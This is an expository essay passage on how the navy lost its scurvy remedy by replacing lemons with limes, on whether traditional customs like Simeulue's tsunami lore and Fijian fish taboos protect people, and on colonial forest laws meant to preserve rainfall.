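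The Admiralty agreed to a general issue of lemon juice the next year. Chick gives the daily ration as an ounce of juice and an ounce and a half of sugar, starting after two weeks at sea. The naval hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 patients with scurvy in 1780 and only two from 1806 to 1810. These figures come from one hospital, and the navy improved its sailors' health in other ways too, but it is hard to see what besides lemon juice could have almost eliminated the disease.

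The navy did not need to know why lemon juice worked as long as it kept buying the same juice. People had two rough explanations. One was that fresh food prevented scurvy. The physician Johann Bachstrom wrote in 1734 that the disease came solely from going without fresh vegetables. The other was that sour things prevented it. In 1617 the surgeon John Woodall had recommended "Lemons, Limes, Tamarinds and Oranges", which are all sour, although tamarinds later did nothing for Lind's patients.

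The belief that fresh food prevents scurvy and the belief that acid does had different implications for storage. In the early eighteenth century, an army surgeon named Kramer, serving in Hungary, asked Vienna for help with scurvy and received a large supply of dried herbs. The herbs didn't work, and thousands of soldiers died. Anyone who thought freshness mattered would have expected this, and a doctor named Cockburn objected for that reason when someone proposed that the navy carry dried spinach. But fresh vegetables rot on a long voyage, while acid keeps for years in a bottle, so the belief in acid was more convenient.

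### From lemons to limes

The Admiralty switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes in about 1860. Limes were cheaper, and BBC's *James Lind* traces the decision to try them to Lind's suggestion that lemons worked through their acidity. BlueSci's *Forgotten Knowledge* adds that people thought limes were more acidic and expected them to work better. The change probably seemed minor, because sailors already called lemon juice "lime juice". In *Observations on the Putrid Ulcer*, Gillespie, a naval surgeon of the 1780s, had asked for the preserved juice of "limes or lemons" as if the two were interchangeable.

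Chick and her colleagues found, in *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (1918), that fresh lime juice was about a quarter as potent against scurvy as fresh lemon juice. A sailor would therefore have needed four ounces of lime juice to match his old ration of lemon juice. The lime juice he actually drank was even weaker than fresh juice, because contact with air and copper pipes had destroyed some of its vitamin C.

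For some years hardly anyone could have noticed that the juice was worthless. People may live on a diet lacking vitamin C for four to eight months before they show clear symptoms of scurvy. (Lind's sailors fell ill much sooner, presumably because they were already short of the vitamin when they left port.) Steamships had made most voyages much shorter than that. A crew could drink worthless juice and land in good health, and the navy would count this as another success for the juice. Its evidence now came mostly from voyages on which nobody would have developed scurvy anyway.

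### The Arctic expedition of 1875

Polar explorers still spent long periods without fresh food. In May 1875 the Admiralty sent 120 men in two ships, the *Alert* and the *Discovery*, to try to reach the North Pole. The Scott Polar Research Institute's *British Arctic Expedition 1875-6* describes how they wintered in the ice and set out in April with sledges, each man hauling more than 100 kg. They had drunk an ounce of lime juice a day on board, but their commander, George Nares, left it out of the sledge rations because it froze solid and melting it would have taken extra fuel.

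Scurvy appeared in the northern party after about 10 days, in the eastern party after 17 and in the western party after 27. By the end of June only nine of the 53 men on the *Alert* were fit for service. The parliamentary record, Hansard's *Navy Report of the Arctic Committee*, lists 60 cases, 58 of them among the sledgers, and three deaths.

An Admiralty committee blamed the outbreak on the lack of lime juice on the sledges, as Hansard also records. Lyon Playfair, a chemist and member of Parliament who supported the committee, told the Commons that scurvy took about six weeks to appear on a ship with poor food. Even by that figure, 10 days was too soon for the sledge rations to have caused it. The men must have run short of vitamin C over the winter, while they were drinking lime juice every day. Nares's first suspicion, that they set out with the "seeds of disease" already in them, was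 closer to the truth than the committee's explanation.

Nares had also given the men a double ration of lime juice before they left. Playfair thought this foolish, and compared it to filling labourers with beefsteak and then working them on gruel. But the body holds a reserve of vitamin C that lasts for months, so the plan might well have worked with lemon juice. Nares knew that sledge parties on earlier expeditions had gone without juice and come back with little or no scurvy. He was relying on experience from before the change to limes, and he had no way of knowing that it no longer applied.

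The records that would have explained the disaster already existed. HMS *Investigator* had carried lemon juice to the Arctic in 1850, and her crew stayed almost free of scurvy through two years of great hardship. Playfair instead urged the Admiralty to concentrate lime juice into lozenges, as Lind had proposed more than a century earlier. He suggested evaporating the juice in a vacuum at moderate temperatures, which would probably have destroyed less vitamin C than Lind's method of evaporating it in a basin, but lime juice contained little of the vitamin to begin with.

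### Blaming the meat

Once lime juice had failed so publicly, doctors looked for other explanations. One was that scurvy was poisoning by ptomaines, which bacteria were thought to produce in badly preserved meat. An expedition to Franz Josef Land between 1894 and 1897 seemed to confirm this. The men in a sledging party took no lime juice but ate a lot of fresh bear meat, and stayed healthy. The men who remained with the ship took lime juice daily but ate canned and salted meat, and got scurvy.

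Vitamin C explains both results, since fresh meat contains some and preserved lime juice contained hardly any. The tainted-meat theory also predicted both. Like the laws that Farr derived from foul air, the theory was wrong but correctly predicted the cases people had looked at. Some of the advice based on it was also good, because explorers who ate fresh meat to avoid poisoning were protecting themselves from scurvy.

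The advice was dangerous when fresh meat ran out. An explorer who believed the theory could feel safe eating any unspoiled food, even if it lacked the vitamin. Robert Falcon Scott's Antarctic expeditions of 1901 and 1910 chose their provisions on this basis. The writer Maciej Cegłowski, on his site Idle Words (2010), writes that Scott left a base full of fresh meat, apples and lime juice in 1911 and walked onto the ice for five months with no protection against scurvy. Chick had little doubt that Scott and his companions had scurvy when they died.

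*The understanding of scurvy during the heroic age of Antarctic exploration* (Guly, 2011) mentions other theories, which attributed scurvy to dirt and damp, to a lack of fruit and vegetables, or to too much acid in the blood. The bacteriologist Almroth Wright, a leading scientist, proposed the last of these within about forty years of the navy's choosing a fruit for its acidity.

Scurvy in babies was a better test of the tainted-meat theory than scurvy in explorers. From the late 1870s, doctors described the disease in infants who lived on cow's milk that had been heated to kill germs. These babies had eaten no meat, and cleaner milk made them more likely to get scurvy. Chick reports that the disease became more common as parents and dairies got better at killing the germs. Fruit juice and green vegetables cured the babies.

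Cegłowski thinks people could hardly have interpreted such evidence correctly without the concept of a vitamin, because nobody could tell which results were the odd ones. *Like a Lemon to a Lime, a Lime to a Lemon* expresses some doubt about this, since even Lind seems to have thought that certain foods contained something that cured scurvy. Cegłowski is probably right that interpreting the evidence required a theory, but the navy could have avoided much of the harm without one. If it had given lemon juice to some crews on long voyages and lime juice to others, much as Lind had compared his six remedies, it would have seen the difference.

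### Guinea pigs and vitamin C

The Norwegian researchers Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich solved the problem partly by luck. Their government had asked for help with a disease of sailors thought to be beriberi, another illness caused by poor diet. In experiments published in 1907, they fed guinea pigs only grain, and the animals died with loose teeth, bleeding and damaged bones, much like people with scurvy. Fresh cabbage, carrots, dandelion leaves or fruit juice prevented this. Guinea pigs, like humans, can't make their own vitamin C. Most animals, including rats, can make it and would have stayed well on the same food.

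During the First World War, army doctors in the Middle East complained that the preserved lime juice they issued did nothing against scurvy. Guinea pigs also get scurvy, so researchers could use them to compare foods directly. Chick and her colleagues at the Lister Institute in London fed the animals different amounts of various foods to find the smallest daily dose of each that protected them.

| Food | Smallest protective daily dose |
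|---|---|
| Raw cabbage | 1.5 g |
| Fresh lemon juice | 1.5 to 2.5 g |
| Raw swede juice | 2.5 ml |
| Raw carrot juice | about 20 ml |
| Grapes | more than 20 g |

Cabbage isn't sour, but it prevented scurvy at least as well as lemon juice. In another test, a monkey developed severe scurvy despite a small daily dose of fresh lime juice, and recovered when the researchers gave it the same amount of fresh lemon juice instead. Samples of the preserved lime juice that the army and navy issued had no measurable effect. Chick's colleague Alice Henderson Smith then searched the Admiralty's records and found that complaints about "lime juice" began after the navy had switched from lemons to limes.

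By about 1920 most scientists accepted that scurvy came from the lack of a vitamin, though a few doubted it until chemists identified the vitamin in 1932. *Vitamin C fortification* credits Albert Szent-Györgyi with first extracting the substance, Norman Haworth with working out its structure, and Charles King and William Waugh with obtaining it from lemon juice. The chemists named it ascorbic acid. The name doesn't support the old belief that acid prevents scurvy, because lemons and limes get nearly all their sourness from citric acid, which does nothing for the disease.

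Lemons contain both acid and the substance that prevents scurvy, and when the navy substituted limes, it kept the acid but lost the active substance. Acidity was a reasonable guide while the remedy was fresh lemon juice. Holst and Frølich even found that acidity helps the vitamin survive in fruit juice and sorrel, so sour plants do have an advantage. But people had learned to trust acid from their experience with oranges and lemons, which gave them no reason to expect the same effect from a different fruit, or from juice that had been boiled or run through copper pipes. Freshness was a better guide because it applied to cabbage and bear meat as well as lemons, and it would have made people suspicious of anything in a bottle.

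Once researchers could measure the vitamin's effect, people could safely rely even on bottled juice. In 1930 and 1931 Augustine Courtauld, a member of a British expedition to Greenland, lived in isolation for seven months on food that contained no vitamin C. He took a dessertspoonful of carefully concentrated lemon juice each day and stayed in perfect health. Tests after his return showed that the juice had lost none of its potency.

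## Customs that protected people without a theory

The navy lost its protection against scurvy by changing a remedy that nobody understood. A community that passes down such a remedy unchanged avoids that mistake, though it may not know whether the remedy ever worked. Researchers have tried to measure the effects of three such customs, which concern tsunamis, late rain and poisonous fish.

### The smong story

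In 1907 an earthquake and tsunami struck Simeulue, an Indonesian island less than 100 km off Sumatra. The islanders call such a wave *smong*, and they have passed on the story of 1907 in songs, rhymes and bedtime tales. The Earth Observatory of Singapore's *The Legend that Saves Lives* gives a version in which people should run for higher ground if the earth shakes violently and the sea draws back.

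*Smong* (McAdoo, Dengler and colleagues, 2006) covers the tsunami of 26 December 2004 on the island of Simeulue. The survey team had expected even worse losses there than on the Sumatran coast, one member recalled (Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group, 2024). Local officials attributed seven deaths to the tsunami, out of a population of 78,128. All the survivors the team interviewed knew about the 1907 tsunami and knew what to do.

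McAdoo and colleagues compared Simeulue with Jantang, on the mainland, where people didn't have the story. The fairest comparison is between Jantang and Langi, a village at the northern end of Simeulue, because the waves were much lower in the island's south.

| | Langi, Simeulue | Jantang, Sumatra |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the epicentre | 40 km | 225 km |
| Time between the shaking and the first wave | 8 minutes | 20 minutes |
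| Height the water reached | 10–15 m | about 19 m or more |
| Population | about 800 | about 10,000 |
| Deaths | none | well over half, by some reports |

The wave left nothing of Langi but concrete foundations. An official warning would have come too late, because analysts need at least 10 minutes to work out whether an earthquake has caused a tsunami. People in Jantang had more than twice as long to escape, but none of the four survivors the team spoke to had connected the shaking with danger.

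The story probably doesn't explain all of the difference. Langi also had high ground close by. Jantang was in a war zone, and many people there mistook the roar of the sea for gunfire and stayed indoors, as they usually did during a fight. Even people who recognised the danger might have hesitated to run into hills where rebels were hiding. Still, 800 people are unlikely to have reached safety within eight minutes unless they already knew why they should run.

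Long, strong shaking was a good sign of a tsunami for the islanders, because on a coast it often means that a large piece of the seabed nearby has moved, which can also set the water moving. McAdoo and colleagues report a rule to run after about a minute of significant shaking. This is simpler than the rule about the sea drawing back, and safer, because anyone in Langi who went to look at the sea first would have lost some of the eight minutes. Watching the sea can also mislead people. A second great earthquake, in March 2005, raised parts of the island, so the water's edge moved out and stayed there. People thought this was a very long retreat of the sea and stayed in the hills for fear of another wave.

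Destructive tsunamis struck Simeulue almost a century apart, so nobody there could have improved the rule by trial and error, and errors in the story could last. The Earth Observatory of Singapore notes that islanders merged two earthquakes of 1907 in the story, one that caused the tsunami and a later one that destroyed many houses. This error did no harm because it didn't change what people should do.

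False alarms might have led people to abandon the custom, as they led Aesop's villagers to ignore the boy who cried wolf, but running uphill takes little time. Suppose only one strong earthquake in 1,000 brings a wave that would kill half the people on the shore, and that everyone who runs survives. Someone with 40 years left to live has about 350,000 hours. By the earlier rule for precautions, running after a strong earthquake saves an average of 0.001 × 0.5 × 350,000 = 175 hours of life and takes perhaps three. Forgetting is probably a greater threat to the custom than false alarms. Pulitzer Center's *Some People on Indonesia’s Simeulue Island Relied on Folklore* (2024) reports that residents are now trying to keep the story alive.

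### Potatoes and the Pleiades

In late June, farmers in the highlands of Peru and Bolivia climb hills at night to look at the Pleiades, a star cluster that then rises shortly before dawn. If the cluster looks large and bright, they plant their potatoes on the usual date. If it looks small and dim, they expect the October-to-March rains to be late and sparse, and they delay planting by several weeks because potatoes sprout poorly in dry soil. They find it reasonable that the stars should look large in a year when the harvest will be large.

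The anthropologist Benjamin Orlove came across the custom in 1973, and the climate scientist Mark Cane heard of it from a guide while on holiday in 1994. With Cane's student John Chiang, they published an explanation in *Forecasting Andean rainfall and crop yield from the influence of El Nino* (2000). In *Etnoclimatología de los Andes* (2004), Orlove and Cane describe how they arrived at it.

In accounts collected from twelve villages, some farmers looked at how bright the stars in a cluster were, some at the cluster's size and some at the date when it first appeared. All three depend on how clear the air is. On a very clear night people can make out 11 stars instead of 6, and the cluster looks about 25% wider.

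The researchers suspected a link with El Niño, the warming of the eastern tropical Pacific that disturbs weather around the world every few years. Records from four weather stations between 1962 and 1988 showed less rain in the highlands in El Niño years, and potato harvests there were smaller too. The researchers still had to explain why the stars looked dim several months earlier. Satellites detected more high cloud over the Andes in late June of El Niño years, but very little dust from the Sahara, another possible cause. Much of this cloud is too thin to see, but it can make the Pleiades between 1.1 and 2.5 times dimmer.

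El Niño causes both the cloud and the drought. It brings high cloud in June, and during the rainy season it changes the high-altitude winds, which then keep moist air from the Amazon out of the highlands. This high cloud changes little from day to day, so one night's observation can be enough.

Orlove and Cane give the correlation between high cloud in June and rain in the following season as −0.3. They estimate that a forecast based on it would be right about 65% of the time, compared with 55 to 60% for the scientific forecasts then available that far ahead. The correlation is useful but modest, accounting for only 9% of the variation in rainfall. It is also based on satellite measurements of cloud, and farmers judging stars by eye may do better or worse. The researchers found only five cases in which someone recorded the farmers' forecast and then checked the harvest, and all five forecasts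 were correct. Guessing would get all five right about 3% of the time, and a method that is right 65% of the time would do so only about 12% of the time. So either the farmers are right more than 65% of the time or these five cases were lucky.

Farmers get feedback on this custom every year, but it is hard to interpret. A farmer would need roughly 45 harvests to tell, with reasonable confidence, a forecast that is right 65% of the time from a coin toss, and few farmers see that many. A village could learn more over several generations. A text from about 1600 describes people predicting a year of plenty when the Pleiades looked large. Columbia University (2000) points out that scientists had been able to forecast El Niño for less than 20 years.

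The custom's age is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it seems. Families in these villages graze their animals together on fallow land, so they have to agree on when to clear the herds off and start planting. Any sign that everyone accepted would help them agree, even one unrelated to rain. The custom might therefore have lasted 400 years without being accurate. The satellite data are much better evidence that it works.

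### Fish that pregnant women avoid

Ciguatera is poisoning from eating tropical reef fish. Microscopic algae make the toxins, which build up as larger fish eat smaller ones. The poisoning causes diarrhoea, joint pain and strange sensations, such as a burning feeling when cold water touches the skin. The toxins can harm a fetus and can reach a baby through breast milk. Nobody can tell which fish are toxic without laboratory tests, and even those are often unreliable.

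Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, studied three villages on the Fijian island of Yasawa. In a random sample of adults, 58% remembered at least one poisoning. Villagers regularly eat the species that cause poisoning, but women observe a taboo on them during pregnancy. About nine in ten women said that moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and sea turtle were forbidden during pregnancy, and very few said this of staples such as yams and cassava.

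The concept behind the taboo is rough. *Adaptive Taboos*, a supplement to Henrich and Henrich's paper, reports that women spoke of "poison fish" and "sliced fish", meaning fish so big that people cut them up with a bush knife. Size is a sensible sign of danger, since large predators accumulate the most toxin. The women agreed that these fish would harm the baby, but not about what the harm would be.

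To see whether the taboos worked, the researchers asked 75 women about 269 pregnancies and every poisoning they could remember.

| Period | Poisonings per 100 women per year | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither pregnant nor breastfeeding | 7.0 | – |
| All of pregnancy | 4.3 | 39% |
| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 4.8 | 31% |
| Breastfeeding | 2.7 | 61% |

Henrich and Henrich estimate the reduction at 30% in pregnancy and 60% during breastfeeding. Their pregnancy figure matches the figure for the last 28 weeks, which is the fairer measure because nausea puts many women off all fish in the first three months.

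Almost every woman kept the taboos, so Henrich and Henrich had nobody to compare them with, and they acknowledge that something else about pregnancy or breastfeeding might explain the lower rates. The reduction was larger during breastfeeding, even though women are less strict then, with only 52% still avoiding shark and 30% turtle. They suggest that women may resist the toxins better after pregnancy, in which case the taboos don't explain the whole 60% reduction.

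During pregnancy, 37% of women avoided octopus and 19% avoided freshwater eel, though neither is toxic. Villagers see freshwater eels as similar to morays, and the researchers think that women who had heard conflicting advice inferred that they should avoid freshwater eels too. The navy made a similar inference from lemons to limes, but a woman who wrongly avoids an eel misses only a meal. The correct taboos meant giving up more food, since the forbidden species made up 17% by weight of the village spear fishermen's catch.

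### Copying people who do well

Women could hardly have worked out these taboos from their own pregnancies. On average they spent 2.7 years of adult life pregnant and 4.7 years breastfeeding. If the taboos account for all of the difference in poisoning rates, they prevent 2.7 × 0.027 + 4.7 × 0.043 ≈ 0.28 poisonings per woman, or about one for every four women. Most women would notice no benefit. Only 4% said they had learned anything about the taboos from direct experience.

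Henrich and Henrich explain the taboos by cultural evolution, in which customs spread or die out depending on whom people copy. Children learn first from their families, who are close at hand and want them to do well. Later they may copy other people who seem more successful, healthier or wiser. Nobody knows whether the best hunter owes his success to his arrows, his early rising or his prayers, so an ambitious boy copies all three. If a custom makes people even slightly healthier, others will copy them a little more often, and the custom will spread even though nobody knows what it does.

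On Yasawa, 77% of women said they had learned the taboos from their mothers. In two of the villages, 23% also mentioned "wise women" and 31% mentioned elders. People there largely agreed on who the wise women were, and one received 60 nominations. The wise women tended to be older and to be known for their knowledge of medicinal plants.

Copying can establish a useful custom, but very slowly if the benefit is small, and preventing one poisoning for every four women is a fairly small benefit. Suppose one woman in ten avoids a toxic fish, and younger women are 10% more likely to copy her because she does. The ratio of women who avoid the fish to women who eat it then grows by 10% each generation, so it takes 46 generations, or more than a thousand years, before nine women in ten avoid it. If younger women were 50% more likely to copy her, it would take 11 generations.

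Villagers may have arrived at some of the taboos more directly, by drawing the natural conclusion that fish that make adults ill are also bad for a baby. They know which fish these are, and they most often blamed their own poisonings on barracuda, red snapper, rock cod and moray eel. That reasoning doesn't explain the taboos on shark and turtle, which villagers don't class as poison fish.

The third village, Bukama, also fits the theory poorly, because nobody there mentioned learning from wise women, yet the taboos were almost the same. Henrich and Henrich suggest that a resort that opened in 1992 and employs most of the adults has changed whom people admire. If they are right, the taboos should drift away from the useful pattern over the next few generations.

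According to the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*, Joseph Henrich concludes from such cases that people often can't see what a step in a traditional practice is for, and that dropping the step because it looks useless can be dangerous. Native American cooks, for example, prepared maize with ash, lye or lime. This releases niacin, a vitamin that the body otherwise can't get from maize. People who live mainly on untreated maize develop a disease called pellagra, and a cook who left out the ash would have had no warning of this.

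### Customs that do harm

Henrich's advice is sound only if harmful customs tend to disappear, and many haven't. Young children who die of diarrhoea usually die of dehydration, so a child with diarrhoea needs extra fluids. Perin, Carvajal-Velez and colleagues (2015), in *Fluid curtailment during childhood diarrhea*, used national surveys from 2010 and 2011 to find out how many children got less to drink than usual.

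| Country | Children with diarrhoea who got less to drink than usual |
|---|---|
| Nigeria | 55% |
| Ethiopia | 49% |
| Uganda | 44% |
| Tanzania | 37% |
| DR Congo | 36% |
| Burkina Faso | 32% |

Adedokun and Yaya (2024), in *Prevalence of oral rehydration solution use and its determinants*, report that diarrhoea kills about half a million children under five each year. They found that only 38% of children with diarrhoea in sub-Saharan Africa received oral rehydration solution, the most effective treatment.

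Parents who withhold drinks from a child with diarrhoea are trying to help. *Harmful practices in the management of childhood diarrhea* (Carter, Bryce and colleagues, 2015), a review of 114 studies from poorer countries, found that many caregivers thought drinking would make the illness worse or that the child could not digest the fluid. In two of the studies, caregivers said they had seen that children who drank less passed less stool. They may well have been right, just as Chadwick was right that flushing the drains removed filth from houses, but they were judging by the wrong outcome. It is easy to see diarrhoea stop, but dehydration is harder to recognise, and most children recover whatever their parents do.

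Custom explains only part of this. Some children refuse to drink, and some health workers have advised mothers to stop breastfeeding during the illness. But Carter and colleagues found that older relatives strongly influenced what parents did, and Fijian women also learned their taboos from older relatives.

Other food taboos also pass from mother to daughter and appear to do harm. According to *Dietary diversity and fish consumption of mothers and their children*, a study of fishing families in Komodo, Indonesia, mothers keep fish from small children because they believe it causes allergies and upset stomachs. In the wet season, 32% of mothers ate fish when their child did not, although fish is among the most nutritious foods they have. The Fijian taboos may also be unusual among pregnancy taboos. *Motivations for food prohibitions during pregnancy and their enforcement mechanisms*, a study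 from Ghana, states that such rules usually conflict with medical dietary advice.

In *Sick Societies* (1992), the anthropologist Robert Edgerton argued against the belief that small traditional societies lived in harmony until outsiders disturbed them. He collected many examples of customs he called maladaptive because they damaged people's well-being. According to Kirkus Reviews, these include food taboos that lead to poor diets and religious beliefs that keep people afraid.

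A custom can also last because it suits the people who enforce it. *Food taboos*, a survey of such rules around the world, describes peoples in Papua New Guinea who forbid menstruating women to eat fresh meat because they believe the hunters' traps will otherwise fail. The rule leaves more meat for everyone else. Copying successful people would not get rid of such a rule and might strengthen it, because those who benefit from it are likely to look successful.

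Believers in cultural evolution can accept all this, since they don't claim that every custom is useful. But their theory is little help in deciding whether to trust a custom unless it also predicts which ones are useful. It implies that copying should work best where a custom makes a large difference to health and the danger stays the same for a long time. Giving a child with diarrhoea enough to drink seems to meet both conditions better than avoiding toxic fish does, since diarrhoea is common and kills many children, while ciguatera is rarely fatal. Yet millions of parents still withhold drinks from children with diarrhoea, while the Fijian villagers avoid the right fish.

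The harm of giving sick children too little to drink was hard to see, because a grandmother who had raised five healthy children looked like a good person to copy whether or not she had done this. But few people could have seen the benefit of the Fijian taboos either, so visibility may not fully explain the difference. Edgerton's general argument therefore seems stronger. Henrich has shown that people can keep a useful custom without knowing its purpose, but a custom's survival is only weak evidence that it is useful.

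### Which customs researchers study

Researchers have not chosen which old customs to study in a way that could show what share of them do any good. McAdoo's team learned how well the smong story worked because a tsunami had just struck Simeulue. An equally sound story on an island that no tsunami has reached would have attracted no survey, and a bad story on an island that was hit might have left few survivors to interview. Cane investigated the Pleiades forecasts because the guide's account struck him, as a climate scientist, as oddly coherent. Orlove had watched the ceremony two decades earlier and written an article about how the groups formed, without asking whether the forecasts came true. Henrich and Henrich looked for fish poisoning because they suspected it would be a serious danger to people who ate so much reef fish.

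Edgerton thought that anthropologists also left things out. They talked among themselves about cruelty and irrational customs they had seen, but many did not publish this for fear of offending the people they had lived with. When they did describe a custom that worked badly, they tended to blame colonial rule for it. Edgerton's own book has the opposite bias, since he was collecting examples of harm. Carter and colleagues found that harmful customs were rarely the main subject of the studies they reviewed, even though medical researchers want to change such customs.

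Researchers can also identify a benefit long after a custom began. *Fish consumption during menarche, menstruation, pregnancy and postpartum in Sikuani women* describes an indigenous people in Colombia whose pregnant women avoid large, sharp-toothed and carnivorous fish for fear of illness from the spirits that protect water animals. The study suggests that the custom may be connected with the pesticides and heavy metals that build up in such fish. Avoiding these fish may well be useful today, but people have used synthetic pesticides for less than a century, so if the custom is older, protection from them cannot be why it arose.

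In a fairer test, researchers would list customs before they knew which ones worked. Henrich and Henrich did this on a small scale by asking about 17 kinds of food, including harmless ones, and so discovered the mistaken taboos on octopus and eel. In Gujarat, India, the agronomist Purshottambhai Kanani has checked several traditional signs of the monsoon. Orlove and Cane report that the golden shower tree did flower most heavily about a month and a half before the rains, as farmers said, and that the wind at the March festival of Holi was generally a good guide to how much rain would fall. But Kanani's test of the wind covered only six years, and hardly anyone has tested such forecasts elsewhere.

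## Early concern about climate, from forests to carbon dioxide

Andean farmers who watch the Pleiades can only adapt to the rain they expect. In the eighteenth century, some European officials in the tropics came to believe that they could protect rainfall by preserving forests, and within a few years they wrote this belief into law. From 1896, the idea that carbon dioxide would warm the earth had much better scientific support, but governments did almost nothing about it for most of a century.

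### Woods for rain

People connected trees with rain long before anyone tested the idea. Columbus thought that the dense forests of the Caribbean caused its midday downpours and that felling tropical forests made the climate drier. The idea gained a mechanism in the eighteenth century, when the English plant physiologist Stephen Hales studied transpiration, the process by which plants draw up water through their roots and release it from their leaves as vapour. If forests put vapour into the air, felling them should leave less water to fall as rain.

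Grove (1992), in *Origins of Western Environmentalism*, describes how Hales urged the protection of forests to his friend Soame Jenyns, a member of Parliament and one of the commissioners responsible for settling Tobago. Hales could also point to Barbados and Jamaica, where planters had cleared land for sugar and lost much of the soil.

Britain gained Tobago, St Vincent, Dominica and Grenada from France in 1763. A royal proclamation of March 1764 set out how commissioners should survey the islands and sell the land. Byer's *Reserving Space* quotes its instruction to keep some woodland in each part of each island, "to preserve the seasons so essential to the fertility of the islands" and to supply timber. Settlement maps of Tobago marked about a fifth of the island as "reserved in wood for rains". An ordinance of 1776 protected the forest on the island's main ridge, and the reserve still exists.

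The French acted almost as quickly on Mauritius, in the Indian Ocean. Pierre Poivre, a former missionary who had studied forestry in India and China, warned in 1763 that clearing tropical forests would reduce rainfall. He took charge of the island's administration in 1767, and two years later he and the governor signed rules requiring landowners to keep a quarter of their land as forest, particularly on steep slopes, and to replant bare ground. The rules also banned felling trees within 200 yards of water. Grove's *Conserving Eden* (1993) adds that the British kept a later French forest law when they took the island in 1810. By then St Vincent had its own law, the King's Hill Act of 1791, which also protected a forest for the sake of the climate.

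The Mauritius rules would have been worth having even if trees had no effect on rain, because forests also limit erosion. Forest on a steep slope holds the soil in place, and trees beside a stream help keep mud out of the water. Poivre's rules were strictest in these places.

### Who lost the land

The proclamation of 1764 provided for sugar planters, poorer white settlers and even French residents who swore loyalty to the British Crown. Byer points out that it did not mention the Caribs, now called Kalinago, who already lived on some of the islands and held land in common. The surveyors also left them off their maps. The reserve on Tobago became Crown land, with no provision for common use, and within twenty years the Caribs no longer existed as a separate population there.

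On St Vincent the Caribs refused to let the British survey their land, and planters bought lots while ownership of the land was still in dispute. After years of fighting, the British defeated the Caribs in 1797 and deported the Black Caribs to Central America. Many of the Black Caribs were descendants of Africans who had escaped slavery.

Byer regards the reserves as an instrument of this conquest because they supplied plantations and garrisons with timber and closed land to the people who had used it. She is right that the reserves served the plantations, but the Caribs would probably have lost most of their land anyway, since planters wanted the best soil and the reserves covered only a fifth of Tobago. The reserves did take away some places where people might have continued to live, and the officials did not take this loss into account.

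In the nineteenth century, foresters also persuaded colonial governments to turn large areas of common land into state forests, and local people in India and Africa often resisted. *Conserving Eden* notes that Venetian peasants had resisted centuries earlier by sabotaging and burning the state's forests.

### A lake in Venezuela

The best-known evidence for the theory came from Lake Valencia. The Prussian naturalist Alexander von Humboldt, who travelled in the Americas from 1799 to 1804, found that the lake was shrinking and blamed planters who had cleared the forest around it. Years later he encouraged the French scientist Jean-Baptiste Boussingault to visit the lake. By then a slave uprising during the revolution had destroyed the plantations, the trees had returned and the lake seemed to have risen.

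As a natural experiment, this was much weaker than John Snow's later comparison of neighbours with different water companies. Boussingault compared one lake at two times, and anything else that changed in between could have raised its level. Researchers now generally think rainfall varied for reasons unrelated to the trees.

The American writer George Perkins Marsh gave the theory its widest audience with *Man and Nature* (1864). He reported that most foresters and physicists who had studied the question thought that cutting down forests reduced rainfall. He acknowledged that the evidence conflicted, that nobody could measure a forest's effect much beyond its own edge, and that vapour from its leaves might fall as rain nearby or blow far away. He still wanted forests protected, because losing them might do great damage.

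In India, East India Company officials had further reasons to listen. Felling on the Malabar Coast had caused so much erosion that valuable harbours silted up. In 1852 a group of Scottish surgeons and botanists warned that more felling could reduce rainfall, weaken rivers and cause famine. One of them, Edward Balfour, had observed the forest laws on Mauritius and thought they worked. Severe droughts in the late 1830s, the early 1860s and 1877–78 each led quickly to stronger protection for forests.

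Grove concludes that states protect the environment only when they see a direct threat to their economic interests. Hugh Cleghorn, who ran the Madras forest department, seems to have thought so too. He worried about the loss of species, but when he wrote to the government he emphasised climate and timber supply. Reviews in History's *Green Imperialism*, a review of Grove's longer book on the subject, calls his evidence impressive but argues that he gives tropical islands too much credit for the rise of environmental concern, and European cities and farming too little.

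The theory was vague enough to fit almost any view of who was at fault. At the Royal Geographical Society in 1865, the naturalist James Fox Wilson blamed the drying of southern Africa on Africans who burned trees and pasture. Francis Galton blamed the cheap axes that Europeans had sold them. Colonel George Balfour, Edward's brother, blamed European planters for the loss of rain in India, while the explorer David Livingstone thought the causes were natural. None of them had measurements that could show who was right.

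### Why scientists gave the theory up

Alarm about forests and rain was greatest between the 1850s and the 1880s, when foresters from Algeria to Australia planted trees to push back deserts. The hope of a better climate also encouraged Europeans to settle the dry interiors of South Australia and South Africa. Some early ventures did well because the rains happened to be good, then failed when the rains returned to normal. Most of the imported trees would not grow without water, so they could not bring the rain that people had hoped for.

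Meteorologists were also collecting longer records. Julius von Hann, whose handbook of climatology came out in 1883, doubted the measurements behind the theory and thought natural variation explained the changes better. In 1905 Gifford Pinchot, the head of the US Forest Service, wrote that the best evidence showed no fall in American rainfall over a century in which people had burned and cut immense forests. The public was slower to change its mind. Between the 1860s and the 1930s, 77% of Australian newspaper articles on the question said that forests influenced the climate.

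Foresters retreated to the testable claim that forests increase the flow of streams. In 1935 the South African government opened a research station near Stellenbosch, where Christiaan Wicht designed a paired catchment experiment, in which researchers measure the streams from two similar neighbouring valleys, plant trees in one and leave the other alone. Wicht reported in 1949 that the planted trees used up water that would otherwise have reached the stream.

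Hales was right that trees release a great deal of water, but people downstream lose that water, because the vapour usually falls as rain somewhere else, if it falls at all. A government that plants trees in a dry valley to secure its water may therefore end up with less. Like the flushing of London's sewers, such planting follows sensibly from a theory but makes the problem worse. South Africa now restricts planting where water is scarce.

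### How much rain forests recycle

By the 1970s most hydrologists thought forests had no effect on rainfall, except perhaps in the Amazon and on misty mountains. Climate models and measurements in the Brazilian rainforest then revived part of the old theory. *Origin and fate of atmospheric moisture over continents* (van der Ent et al., 2010) estimates that about 40% of the rain that falls on land comes from water that evaporated from land.

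About a third of the Amazon's rain originates within the basin, and plants have transpired two-thirds of that, according to Staal and colleagues in *Forest-rainfall cascades buffer against drought across the Amazon* (2018). Transpiration within the basin therefore supplies about 22% of its rain. In *Tropical deforestation causes large reductions in observed precipitation* (2023), Smith, Baker and Spracklen used satellite records from across the tropics and found that each percentage point of forest lost reduced rainfall by about 0.25 mm a month, measured over areas 200 km across. At that rate, losing 40% of the forest would reduce rainfall by 10 mm a month.

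The effect was clear only over distances of more than 50 km. Tobago is about 40 km long and gets its moisture from the surrounding ocean, so the reserve could not have added much to the island's rain. The theory was closer to right about continental forests such as the Amazon than about the small islands where officials first acted on it.

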